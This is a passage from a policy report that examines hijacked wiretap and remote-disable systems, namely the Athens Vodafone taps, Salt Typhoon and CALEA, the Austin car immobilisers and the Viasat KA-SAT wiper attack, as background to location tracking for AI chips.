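Regulators fined both companies. In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network adequately. Vodafone called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless", complained that officials had not yet questioned Ericsson, and said it would appeal (Leyden, *Vodafone fined €76m over Greek wiretap scandal*). In September 2007 ADAE fined Ericsson €7.36 million, an amount based on its turnover in Greece (The Register, *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal*, 2007). A month later the telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules (Belic, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*, 2007).

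The three fines total about €102 million. They concern how well the companies guarded the network, so they don't indicate whether the culprit was a Vodafone engineer or a foreign spy. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought the accusations did harm by turning the two companies that held the evidence into defendants.

### Insiders, contractors and outsiders

ADAE believed that Vodafone employees had taken part. Its 2006 report accused five senior technicians of installing the software and implicated an Ericsson technician, according to Smith. Neos Kosmos reports that the authority considered insiders "absolutely necessary" for certain phases of the operation. Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote a year later that inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of it and thought that somebody could have done the whole job remotely.

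The skill needed to write the software does little to identify the culprit. Few people anywhere could write AXE code of this quality, but an unusual number of them lived in Athens, where Intracom Telecom had developed software for the AXE under contract to Ericsson for 15 years. One of the four exchanges stood on Intracom's main campus. A local culprit is therefore possible, but this doesn't implicate any particular person, and a foreign intelligence service could have found the same expertise.

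### The case against US intelligence

Suspicion fell on the United States early. At the February 2006 press conference, ministers said the shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens, and the US embassy was in the area the antennas covered, as were many other buildings.

Investigators later found better evidence. According to The Intercept, which obtained a confidential prosecutor's report of June 2015, someone had put the SIM card from one of the shadow phones into a handset registered to the embassy. Investigators traced more than 40 calls between that shadow phone and embassy numbers, including those of the Marine guard and the FBI office. The same shadow phone had also called numbers in Maryland towns near NSA headquarters, using another SIM card.

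In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee on a charge of espionage. The warrant was based on the allegation that he had bought four mobile phones in Piraeus in June 2004, three of which served as shadow phones, according to Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015). The Intercept identified him as William Basil, a CIA officer working under diplomatic cover. In its account of the prosecutor's report, the shop's manager recognised Basil's wife from pictures of the couple, and the prosecutor concluded that she had acted on his behalf. Basil did not respond to the reporters, and a cousin said that he could not have done it. A prosecutor later proposed trying him for spying, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. No conviction on these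 accusations is publicly known.

If the SIM card evidence is sound, it connects the shadow phones to the embassy, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. The evidence doesn't show who wrote the software or who got it into the exchanges.

The Intercept also had NSA documents, leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, that describe the agency's largest ever deployment in support of an Olympic Games. One passage states that the agency's hacking unit carried out operations "against Greek communications providers" as part of the preparations. The passages The Intercept quotes do not mention Vodafone's exchanges or the tapping of ministers. Another of the documents, a 2012 presentation, is about exploiting other countries' lawful interception systems in general. It names Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt as countries of interest, and refers to some 60 ways of recognising data from firms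 and industry groups that develop such systems, including Ericsson. The presentation is good evidence that at least one intelligence service saw police wiretap functions as something it could exploit, whoever was behind the Athens taps.

The most detailed account, and the hardest to check, comes from an unnamed former US intelligence official, who told The Intercept that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval to look for terrorists during the Games. According to the official, the NSA was supposed to remove the taps afterwards but only switched them off, and later switched them on again to spy on Greek officials without telling the CIA's station chief in Athens. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

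Part of the official's account fits the record, in particular the removal of some software in late September and the new code a few days later. The claim that the Greeks discovered the operation and triangulated its signals back to the embassy fits badly, because Ericsson found the operation while looking into lost text messages, and Prevelakis and Spinellis write that investigators missed their chance to triangulate the phones.

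If the official is right that the Greek government secretly let a foreign agency use the function, in breach of Greek law, the first weeks were closer to misuse by the authorised party, and the hijack began when the taps came back on. Without that permission, it was a hijack from the first day.

### What a dormant function was worth

In every version of events, unauthorized users spied on the Greek government with the interception software, even though it had been left switched off and the Greek police had not yet used it. Spinellis (2007) noted that Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, took the affair as evidence that interception interfaces built into networks become inviting targets.

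The RES's contribution is harder to judge. Intruders who could rewrite 29 blocks of a running exchange might also have been able to write the call-copying code. The RES saved them that work and gave them a tested function that was in every upgraded exchange. The case therefore supports the claim that built-in access makes such an attack easier, but it does not show that Vodafone's network would have been secure without that access.

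The Intercept calls the lack of a management system (IMS) the opening that the operation needed, because without one there was no audit trail. But even an audit with an IMS might have found nothing, since the intruders had kept their numbers out of the exchange's register. Buying the IMS would probably have helped most by giving some of Vodafone's staff a reason to look at the interception function regularly. Prevelakis and Spinellis wanted more than that, including monitoring on a separate computer that rogue software in the exchange could not reach.

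They also thought that the companies already had the information they needed to find the intruders much sooner. Whenever certain people used their phones, one of 14 prepaid phones received a call, and a statistical search of the call records might have revealed the pattern. Vodafone's marketing staff did that sort of analysis on customers, but nobody did it for security.

So the discovery depended on a programming mistake on an exchange that the intruders were still testing. The February upgrade had already erased the code from one exchange, and if Vodafone had upgraded the other three in the same way, the software could have vanished before anyone knew it was there. The small number of known hijacks of wiretap systems is therefore weak evidence that hijacks are rare.

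How the intruders first got into the exchanges is still unknown. Stopping an employee with a legitimate password, a contractor with a visitor's badge or a hacker in another country would have required different precautions in each case, and the logs that might have shown who was responsible no longer exist.

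## Salt Typhoon: intruders in United States telecom networks and wiretap systems

In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government, whom officials call Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American broadband companies. The hackers might also have reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. These systems were in use and held real court orders, whereas Vodafone Greece had never used its interception function for the police. CALEA, a 1994 wiretap law, required the American companies to have such systems, and within days critics were blaming the law for the breach. Officials' later disclosures support only part of that criticism.

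### What CALEA requires of carriers

Police once tapped a landline by clipping a wire to it at the local exchange. By the early 1990s this often failed, because digital exchanges could forward calls elsewhere and carry several conversations on one line, and mobile phones had no line to clip. According to *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024), the FBI responded in 1992 by proposing that phone companies build wiretapping into their equipment, but the companies and civil liberties groups defeated the proposal. Two years later Congress passed a new bill, CALEA, which offered $500 million towards converting old exchanges. The conversion cost far more than that, which led to several court fights. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, has long criticized the law.

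Carriers must make wiretaps possible and also secure the systems they use for them. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the rules under section 105 of the act require each carrier to supervise the employees involved, prevent any interception without proper authorisation, and keep secure records of every interception, including unauthorised ones. Each carrier also files its policies with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry.

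In 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, assured Congress that CALEA would cover only telephones, and the law's text exempted "information services". In 2003 the FBI asked for an extension to calls made over the internet. Two years later the FCC applied CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the extension by two votes to one, and the dissenting judge called the decision "gobbledygook".

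Because CALEA is complicated to implement, wiretapping now involves intermediary firms as well as equipment makers, carriers and the police. These firms deliver the taps to the agencies for many small and medium carriers. Carriers may send the results over the internet instead of over leased lines, which were easier to secure. According to Landau, a mobile carrier's main subscriber database also records whether a customer is under a wiretap order. When that customer roams, the visited network consults the database, and its operator learns of the order. Several companies can therefore know about one tap. Landau says only that CALEA "appears" to have made hacking easier in these ways, since the technical details of the breach are not public.

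### Warnings from 1994 onwards

David Farber, later the FCC's chief technologist, told a House subcommittee in 1994 that rewriting the telephone network's software within three years risked errors that could endanger the economy and public health. He worried more about reliability than espionage. In 1997 three civil liberties groups, including EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), objected to putting CALEA into effect before the industry had settled its security procedures, but the work went ahead. That year a teenager got into a Massachusetts telephone exchange from the internet because it did not require callers to prove who they were. He cut off the control tower of Worcester's airport for six hours. He did not touch any wiretaps, but carriers were about to install them in exchanges like this one.

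When the FCC extended CALEA to internet calls, Landau, Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze objected that phone companies would not pay to make wiretap software robust because they do not need it for their own business. They also warned that few friendly outsiders would see the code and report mistakes, while the criminals and foreign spies most likely to find holes would keep quiet about them.

Landau also cites Blaze's 2005 experiments on evading wiretaps, in which he and his students fooled the equipment about which numbers a target had dialled and even whether a call was in progress. We can learn little about hijacking from these experiments, but her other evidence is more relevant. The American standard for CALEA-compliant exchanges set no authentication requirements for access to the tapped calls and data. In 2010 Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, studied a Cisco design for the European equivalent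 and found that unauthorised people could use it to intercept communications.

In 2011 Landau asked FCC staff whether their oversight of CALEA included threat modelling, the systematic study of who might attack a system and how. For most of the meeting they did not understand her question, and near the end the engineers and lawyers told her "we never thought about this". Later that year Dickie George, who had been a technical director at the NSA, told her that manufacturers had to submit to the agency any exchange intended for Defense Department use, and that the agency had found security problems in every one it tested. This account is second-hand and omits how serious the problems were, but the NSA had the skill to find them and no obvious reason to exaggerate.

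### From the first reports to 2026

The FBI had been investigating since late spring or early summer of 2024, months before the intrusions became public. T-Mobile found the hackers on its own. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how, after months of searching, the company's security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. T-Mobile largely avoided the damage that other carriers suffered.

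In late October 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, confirmed that actors affiliated with China had got into commercial telecom networks. Their fuller joint statement of 13 November confirmed that the actors had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of "a limited number of individuals", mostly in government or politics, and copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

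On 3 December a senior FBI official briefed reporters. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), the hacking had by then affected about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile. Earlier press reports said the hackers had accessed the communications of about 150 people. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the bulk records showed where, when and with whom customers communicated, but contained no audio or text. CISA's Jeff Greene said he could not be certain that the hackers were gone.

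The counts have grown since, partly because people have counted different things. The FCC's *Empowering Resilience Through Proactive Cybersecurity Measures* reports at least eight affected American communications companies as of 4 December 2024, and officials later spoke of nine. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, the FBI's deputy assistant director for cyber intelligence, estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries and described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, 2026). In August 2026 SC Media reported hundreds of affected companies, including Charter, Windstream and the satellite operator Viasat.

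### Confirmed, reported and inferred

Officials have confirmed the three kinds of theft in the November statement. An FBI official also told reporters on 3 December that the hackers had accessed the wiretap environment that CALEA governs. The official spoke anonymously, but the government had called the press conference, so this counts as the FBI's position.

The November statement does not specify what the hackers copied. "Information that was subject to" a court order could mean the list of people under surveillance, the call data that a carrier had collected on them for the police, or recordings of their calls. Any of these would be a serious loss, but only the list would show China everyone the Americans were watching.

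Other claims come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal's sources believed the hackers might have had access to the wiretap infrastructure "for months or longer". Some reports also say the hackers listened to calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) says that access to lawful-intercept systems let the hackers target those calls directly. If so, they used the police's wiretap system to tap people, as the intruders in Athens did. But the FBI and CISA listed the compromised communications and the copied court-order information as separate items, and did not say that one had led to the other. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* carries a Reuters report that officials alleged the theft of "telephone audio intercepts", which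 could fit either reading.

The remaining claims are inferences. EFF (2024), writing days after the first report, said that the path built for law enforcement "was apparently compromised and used by China-backed hackers", and that this path probably existed because of laws like CALEA. Landau wrote that the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, but noted that the Journal had not explicitly said so. Others repeated such judgements less carefully. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, quoted EFF and then said that this was not the first time hackers had exploited CALEA's back doors.

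### Whether the wiretap systems were the way in

At two companies, the hackers did not first get in through the wiretap systems. An FBI official said forensic analysis showed them looking around other parts of the network "before pivoting to the CALEA system and surrounding devices". The official also said the wiretap environment was not necessarily the first point of entry in all cases, which leaves open that it was in some.

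Officials' statements suggest that the hackers got in through ordinary weaknesses. They often went after features specific to Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, and they reached some carriers through overseas servers. On the day of the briefing, CISA (2024) and agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued advice for carriers. Much of it was basic, such as changing default passwords, keeping an inventory of devices, turning off an old remote-control program called Telnet, and managing equipment over a separate network. Machtinger said in 2026 that "the most basic vulnerabilities" were still the entry points. He said spy agencies do use previously unknown flaws against well-defended systems, but the FBI did not see that in Salt Typhoon.

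The FBI has a reason to favor this account, because it depends on CALEA for its wiretaps and a finding that the law had let China in would strengthen the case for repeal. But the official described specific forensic results when the investigation was far from over. Later evidence could have contradicted them and embarrassed the bureau, but nobody has publicly produced any.

In November 2024, Landau suggested another route. Because several carriers had been breached at about the same time, the intruders might have first entered through one of the intermediary firms that deliver wiretaps. The wiretap systems would then have been both the way in and a target. This was a reasonable guess before the FBI's briefing and remains possible for some victims, but it does not fit the two cases the official described. A House report describes a possible route unrelated to wiretaps. According to *Chinese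 carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026), three Chinese state carriers kept equipment and network links in the United States, and the House investigators tie these footholds to the Salt Typhoon hack.

EPIC's position includes both explanations, wiretap access and other weaknesses in the telephone network. In November 2024 it reposted a passage from Landau's article that calls wiretapping in a telephone exchange "an architected security breach". Two years later it won the release of a 2022 government report on network weaknesses unrelated to police access. As far as the public record shows, the wiretap systems were a target that the hackers reached after getting in elsewhere. EFF was right that the hackers got into the law-enforcement path and that such paths attract foreign spies. But it wrote that the hack "took advantage of" these systems, which many readers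 would take to mean that the hackers came in through them.

### Why the list may be worth more than the calls

Suppose a foreign service runs ten agents in the United States and obtains the list of phone numbers under court-ordered surveillance. Three of its agents are on the list. The service can bring those three home, stop contacting them, or use them to feed the FBI false information. It can also trust the other seven more. It would learn nothing new from recordings of the three agents' calls, since it already knows what they are doing.

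China would also learn from the list which Russian, Iranian and other agents the Americans had identified, Landau points out, so American intelligence would have to treat those operations as compromised too. She compares the loss to putting Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who secretly worked for Moscow, in charge of the FBI's Russian counterintelligence. She acknowledges that all this depends on the hackers having obtained the wiretap orders.

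Recordings of a politician's calls can be very valuable, but they cover one person and may soon be out of date. The list of wiretap targets summarises years of counterintelligence work, and it is much smaller and easier to steal. A register of exported AI chips would similarly show a thief which machines the authorities were following.

The FBI may still be watching an agent who is missing from one carrier's stolen wiretap list, either through another carrier or by other means. Breaking into nine carriers reduces that uncertainty. The list would also be of little use to Beijing if the hackers saw only taps on drug dealers. The FBI official confirmed that CALEA systems handle orders under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law for wiretapping suspected spies, but declined to say which of the systems under that act the hackers had reached.

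### The FBI's own surveillance system, 2026

The FBI also keeps such lists. On 17 February 2026 it began investigating abnormal activity on one of its networks. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) broke the news for CNN on 5 March in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, citing a source who said the FBI used the network to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants.

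The Justice Department told Congress that the intruders had used infrastructure belonging to a commercial internet provider's vendor to get past the FBI's controls. On 23 March officials classed the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for intrusions likely to harm national security or expose a significant amount of personal information. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, says the notice did not name a culprit or identify the compromised data.

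Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breached system was unclassified and held data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a target communicates with but not what they say. They said the breach had exposed targets' phone numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it, and CNN found no clear connection to Salt Typhoon.

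If the two people are right, an outsider obtained part of a surveillance list without accessing a phone company's wiretap equipment, so better security at the carriers would not have protected that information.

### Encrypted messaging and the FCC's reversal

The government also advised the public to use encryption. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports that Greene recommended it to keep communications safe, and Lawfare, a national security publication, devoted a podcast to the FBI's recommendation of encrypted messaging apps. Like AT&T's encrypting telephone of 1992, these apps scramble a message before it reaches the carrier, so neither a hacker there nor the police can read it. The FBI had spent three decades trying to prevent this. It may still want access, but its advice suggests that officials did not expect the carriers to secure their networks soon.

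On 16 January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. A carrier that neglected certain cybersecurity practices could therefore be breaking the law. The FCC proposed detailed rules at the same time.

The dispute was over how much of a carrier's network section 105 covers. Its rules concern unauthorised interception, which a carrier could read as applying only to the wiretap equipment. The January ruling applied section 105 to the surrounding network too. At the two companies the FBI described, the hackers reached the wiretap system from elsewhere in the network. That is an engineering argument for the wider reading, but it does not settle the legal question of whether Congress intended that reading in 1994.

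On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. In its official notice (FCC, 2025), the commission said that the ruling "misconstrued" the act, was vague, had given the public no chance to comment, and was an "ineffective response" to Salt Typhoon. It preferred to work with the companies, which it said had shown stronger security after months of talks. The industry agreed, and USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) called the requirements counterproductive. Cole's *FCC Rescinds Contested Biden-Era Cybersecurity Ruling* (2025) reports that a Democratic commissioner said the vote gutted the agency's response to the attack. Senators Wyden and Warner had asked the administration to encourage the FCC to keep mandatory minimum standards.

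### Would the carriers have been safer without CALEA?

Blaze told a House committee in April 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable". In his testimony, reproduced in *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025), he argued that the law's requirements had hardly changed in 30 years while the networks had changed completely, which gave eavesdroppers many more places to attack. He also said that breaking into a telecom network was now little different from any other computer intrusion. That second point weakens the case against CALEA in particular, because it implies that the hackers would have got in even without the law.

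Showing that CALEA made the breach worse would require comparing the breach with the same attack on the same networks without the mandated wiretap systems. CALEA's effect may differ for each type of data the hackers took.

| What the hackers took | Without CALEA | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Call records in bulk | Carriers would still have kept them, for billing among other things | Theft confirmed; nothing suggests that it required a wiretap system |
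| Calls and messages of a few people | The hackers would have needed another way to intercept them | Compromise confirmed; method not officially explained |
| Information subject to court orders | Carriers would have held some, probably more scattered | Copying confirmed; amount and exact kind unknown |

The bulk records were probably the largest theft by volume, and CALEA had little to do with it. Its role in the interception is harder to judge because the telephone network has other weaknesses that eavesdroppers can use. The 2022 report that EPIC obtained, which CISA had commissioned and withheld for four years, warned that outsiders could compromise American networks "from anywhere in the world". The weaknesses lie in SS7 and Diameter, the protocols that telephone networks use to exchange instructions about calls and customers (Scott, 2026, *CISA Report Obtained by EPIC Confirms Critical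 Vulnerabilities in U.S. Telecommunication Networks*). Because the report predates the discovery of Salt Typhoon, it cannot show which method the hackers used, but it does show that they had alternatives to the wiretap systems.

CALEA most likely added to the damage by making court-order information more exposed. On Landau's account, the law appears to have made lists of wiretaps larger and easier to access, because carriers now store the orders centrally and software has replaced most of the people who used to handle them. But such lists existed before CALEA, since any company that answers court orders has to keep some record of them. In the 1980s phone companies kept databases of their taps at a few offices in each city, and a hacker named Kevin Poulsen got into those of Pacific Bell in California. The Chinese hackers who found a database of surveillance targets in 2010 had broken into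 Google, whose email service CALEA does not cover.

Three facts would do much to settle the question: how the hackers entered the other carriers, whether they added their own targets to a wiretap system, and how many court orders they could read from one break-in. The carriers and the FBI may know some of this, but many of the breached systems did not properly log device activity, so part of the answer may be lost.

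## Remote-disable systems used by the wrong people: Texas cars in 2010, Viasat modems in 2022

The intruders in Athens and in the American carriers wanted information, so it suited them if phones kept working. Someone who takes over a remote-disable system can stop other people's machines, as has happened in at least two well-documented cases. In Austin, Texas, in 2010, somebody used a car dealer's debt-collection system to immobilise more than a hundred customers' cars. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders disabled at least 40,000 satellite modems on a European network owned by the American company Viasat.

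### A car dealer's immobiliser

Texas Auto Center sold cars to people who could not otherwise get credit. In return, buyers let the dealer mount a small box under the dashboard (ABA Journal, *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*). If a buyer missed payments, the dealer could use the box to sound the horn or stop the car from starting. The dealer told the Associated Press that it used the horn when repossession agents suspected an owner of hiding a car (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). Buyers agreed to the box at purchase but could not refuse later commands.

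The system, Webtech Plus, came from Pay Technologies, a Cleveland company. Staff entered commands on a website, and a network similar to a pager network carried them to the cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars*. Anyone with a web browser and a valid password could therefore immobilise a car.

In February 2010 the dealer dismissed a 20-year-old debt collector and closed his account. Police said he then logged in with a former colleague's password. ITBusiness.ca reports that he began with particular customers, found he could open the file of every car fitted with a box, and worked his way down the list. The list had 1,100 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*.

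From mid-February, the dealer's employees noticed strange changes in their business records. One entry listed the rapper Tupac Shakur, who died in 1996, as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle. Customers soon called to say that their cars would not start or that the horn would not stop. Some paid for tow trucks, some disconnected the battery to stop the noise, and some lost wages because they could not get to work. The dealer first blamed mechanical faults. Then employees found that somebody had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the company that made the boxes.

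Press reports do not give the day the dealer realised it had an intruder. If the altered records began in mid-February and most complaints came at the end of the month, the dealer took between several days and a few weeks to find the cause. The trouble stopped only when the dealer reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

Tracing the culprit was easy by comparison. Pay Technologies had logged the internet address of whoever used the colleague's account, and police matched it to the former employee. The intruders in Athens had been able to switch off the exchange's log, but here Pay Technologies held the records, and a dealer's password presumably gave no control over them. Police arrested the man on 17 March and charged him with felony breach of computer security. The press accounts don't give the outcome of the case.

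The former employee's commands were a hijack because he sent them after his dismissal. If he had sent them a week before he was dismissed, they would have been misuse of his position. Webtech Plus would have accepted the commands either way, because the password was valid.

The system had some limits that applied to everyone who logged in. Jim Krueger, a co-owner of Pay Technologies, said a dealer could disable the starter only while the car was stationary, and the horn could not sound between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. (Softpedia, 2010, *Misused a former coworker's credentials*). Customers had complained of horns in the middle of the night, so either they or Krueger was mistaken. If he was right about the starter, nobody could have used the system to stop a moving car.

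### The night of 23–24 February 2022

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat finished buying the satellite and its broadband business in April 2021, but Skylogic, an Italian subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network during the handover. The network served between 110,000 and 120,000 modems.

Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, described the break-in at a conference in August 2023. According to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, intruders repeatedly tried and failed on the evening of 23 February to log into a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that administrators used to reach the control servers in northern Italy. Hours later they "found a credential that worked". The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack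 was two incidents* adds that the intruders then reached servers that showed how many modems were online and, a few hours later, a server that delivered software updates to the modems.

Viasat published its own account, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), five weeks after the attack. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, several modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Starting at about 04:15, tens of thousands of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. The intruders had sent them "legitimate, targeted management commands" that overwrote key data in their flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

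Viasat's account did not explain how a management command could wipe a modem. In *AcidRain*, an analysis for the security company SentinelOne, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen called the account "somewhat plausible but incomplete". They had found a program that wipes modems and routers, which they named AcidRain. Viasat replied that their findings were consistent with its own (The Record, *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*). Raju and Saalman, in *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine*, still described the method as disputed.

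The two accounts fit together if the management system delivered AcidRain and had the modems run it. The researcher Ruben Santamarta took a modem's software apart and found that this was possible, because the management server could install a program on a modem without the modem checking for a signature (Reversemode blog, 2022). If the modems had checked, as AI chips already do for their updates, the intruders would have needed the signing key as well as control of the server to install AcidRain.

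Viasat's account changed on one point. In 2022 the company said it had no evidence that the intruders had used its normal update process, but a year later Colaluca described them using the update server. They may have used the server but bypassed the normal process.

It is unknown how the intruders obtained the working login. According to the 2022 report, a misconfigured VPN appliance was to blame. Colaluca later said that the intruders had not used a default password or a previously unknown software flaw, and that Viasat had considered whether an insider was involved.

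### Who was behind it, and who lost service

On 10 May 2022 Western governments jointly blamed Russia for the Viasat attack. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports that Britain's cyber security agency found it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible. In the American view, given in Blinken's *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022), the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The governments did not publish the underlying intelligence, but the timing supports their conclusion, and no rival explanation has gained ground.

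Most of the modems active in Ukraine went offline. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the invasion, and later said the attack had partially succeeded. Far more of the disabled modems were in other countries. In France, nearly 9,000 subscribers of the provider Nordnet lost their connection, and about a third of the 40,000 customers of bigblu, which sold the service in six EU countries, also had problems (Paganini, 2022, *Thousands of satellite users offline in Europe following a cyberattack*). Raju and Saalman add that the attack disrupted French emergency services.

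The best-known victim outside Ukraine was Enercon, a German manufacturer that monitors and maintains wind turbines for their owners. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported four days after the attack that the company had lost its remote connection to 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a capacity of about 11 gigawatts. Enercon could no longer detect or fix faults remotely, but the turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, and the grid operators could still control them through other connections. The Record later wrote, incorrectly, that the turbines had malfunctioned. According to Power Technology, Germany's cyber security agency expected no effect on the stability of the grid.

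Sources disagree about whether Russia intended all this. Denmark's government concluded that Russia knew the attack would have destructive effects beyond Ukraine (Danish Ministry of Defence, *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*). Guerrero-Saade told MIT Technology Review that the Russians had "messed it up" (*Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion*, 2022). The intruders later targeted individual terminals, so they could be selective, but they used a different technique and may not have known how to confine the wiping to Ukraine.

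Viasat did not know everything that depended on its modems. Colaluca said a large wind farm had relied on the service "unbeknownst to us". The company sold through distributors and rarely dealt with the people who used its equipment.

### Eight weeks to recover

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but the wiped modems stayed offline. Some recovered through an update sent over the satellite link. Others could no longer join the network to receive it, so customers had to wait for new hardware. By 30 March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors.

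The intruders also obstructed the recovery by flooding Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that had dropped off the network could not reconnect. The flooding continued for several weeks. When Viasat found a way to block it, the intruders used their knowledge of the network to keep particular terminals offline, though Colaluca would not say whose.

Enercon's progress is the best public record of how long customers waited. By 22 March it had reconnected just over half of its turbines, and 618 wind farms were still cut off (Enercon). By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, more than 95 per cent were back (Evwind, *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*). Its technicians had replaced the satellite hardware at some sites and switched others to mobile phone networks. Many of the farms had no backup connection, and Enercon then began to offer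 one.

Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore the modems, but the British government quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired". Viasat probably meant that a workshop could restore them but a customer could not. Thousands of the modems never came back into service.

### One login, many machines

| | Austin, 2010 | KA-SAT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | A dismissed employee, according to police | Russia, according to Western governments |
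| Way in | A colleague's password | A working VPN login, which led to the management network |
| Machines stopped | More than 100 of about 1,100 cars | 40,000–45,000 of 110,000–120,000 modems |
| Speed | Car by car, apparently over days | Mostly within 45 minutes |
| Recovery | Trouble ended when the dealer reset its passwords | Up to eight weeks or more; thousands of modems never returned |

The intruders in the two cases had very different resources, but in each case one working login was enough to get started. Texas Auto Center only needed to disable one debtor's car at a time, but any employee's password gave access to the whole list. At Viasat, the intruders had to move through the management network before they could reach the modems. The damage stayed within one consumer section of the network, which Skylogic ran, and the aircraft and government customers that Viasat managed directly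 kept their service.

A hijacked wiretap system takes effort to exploit. The Athens intruders had 14 phones to receive the copied calls, so they could follow only about 14 conversations at once, and somebody had to listen to them or go through the recordings. Disabling machines requires no such follow-up. Once the Viasat intruders could send a destructive command to one KA-SAT modem, sending it to 40,000 took little more work, and the attack was over before Viasat and Skylogic could respond. The Austin case stayed small at least partly because one man was working through a list.

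Only the Austin system was built as a kill switch, though. Nobody had required Viasat to build one, and its modems had no function meant for permanently shutting customers out. The intruders disabled them using the tools that any operator needs to maintain equipment in thousands of homes.

A kill switch adds less risk to a device that already accepts commands from a remote manager than to one that doesn't, because anyone who takes over as manager can already attack the device. But the KA-SAT intruders also needed a program that could wipe that kind of modem. A built-in disable command would have made that program unnecessary, much as Ericsson's interception software saved the Athens intruders from writing their own. A government kill switch would also give more people the power to issue commands, and any of them could lose a password or key.

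A purpose-built disable switch can be easy to reverse. The boxes in Austin blocked the starter without damaging the car, while AcidRain erased data the modems needed to get back online. But reversibility doesn't limit the damage if an intruder can also install software on the device, because they can wipe it instead of using the switch.

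## Location tracking for AI chips

Intruders could wipe Viasat's modems because the modems carried out commands from a central server. The tracking Congress is considering for AI chips involves no such commands. A chip, its owner or an inspector would report the chip's location. Since these reports could not disable a chip, anyone who hijacked the system would at first gain information about the chips but no control over them.

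Location tracking is meant to catch smugglers. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that smuggled chips usually pass through a distributor or shell company in a third country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has too few resources to trace these shipments.

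### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

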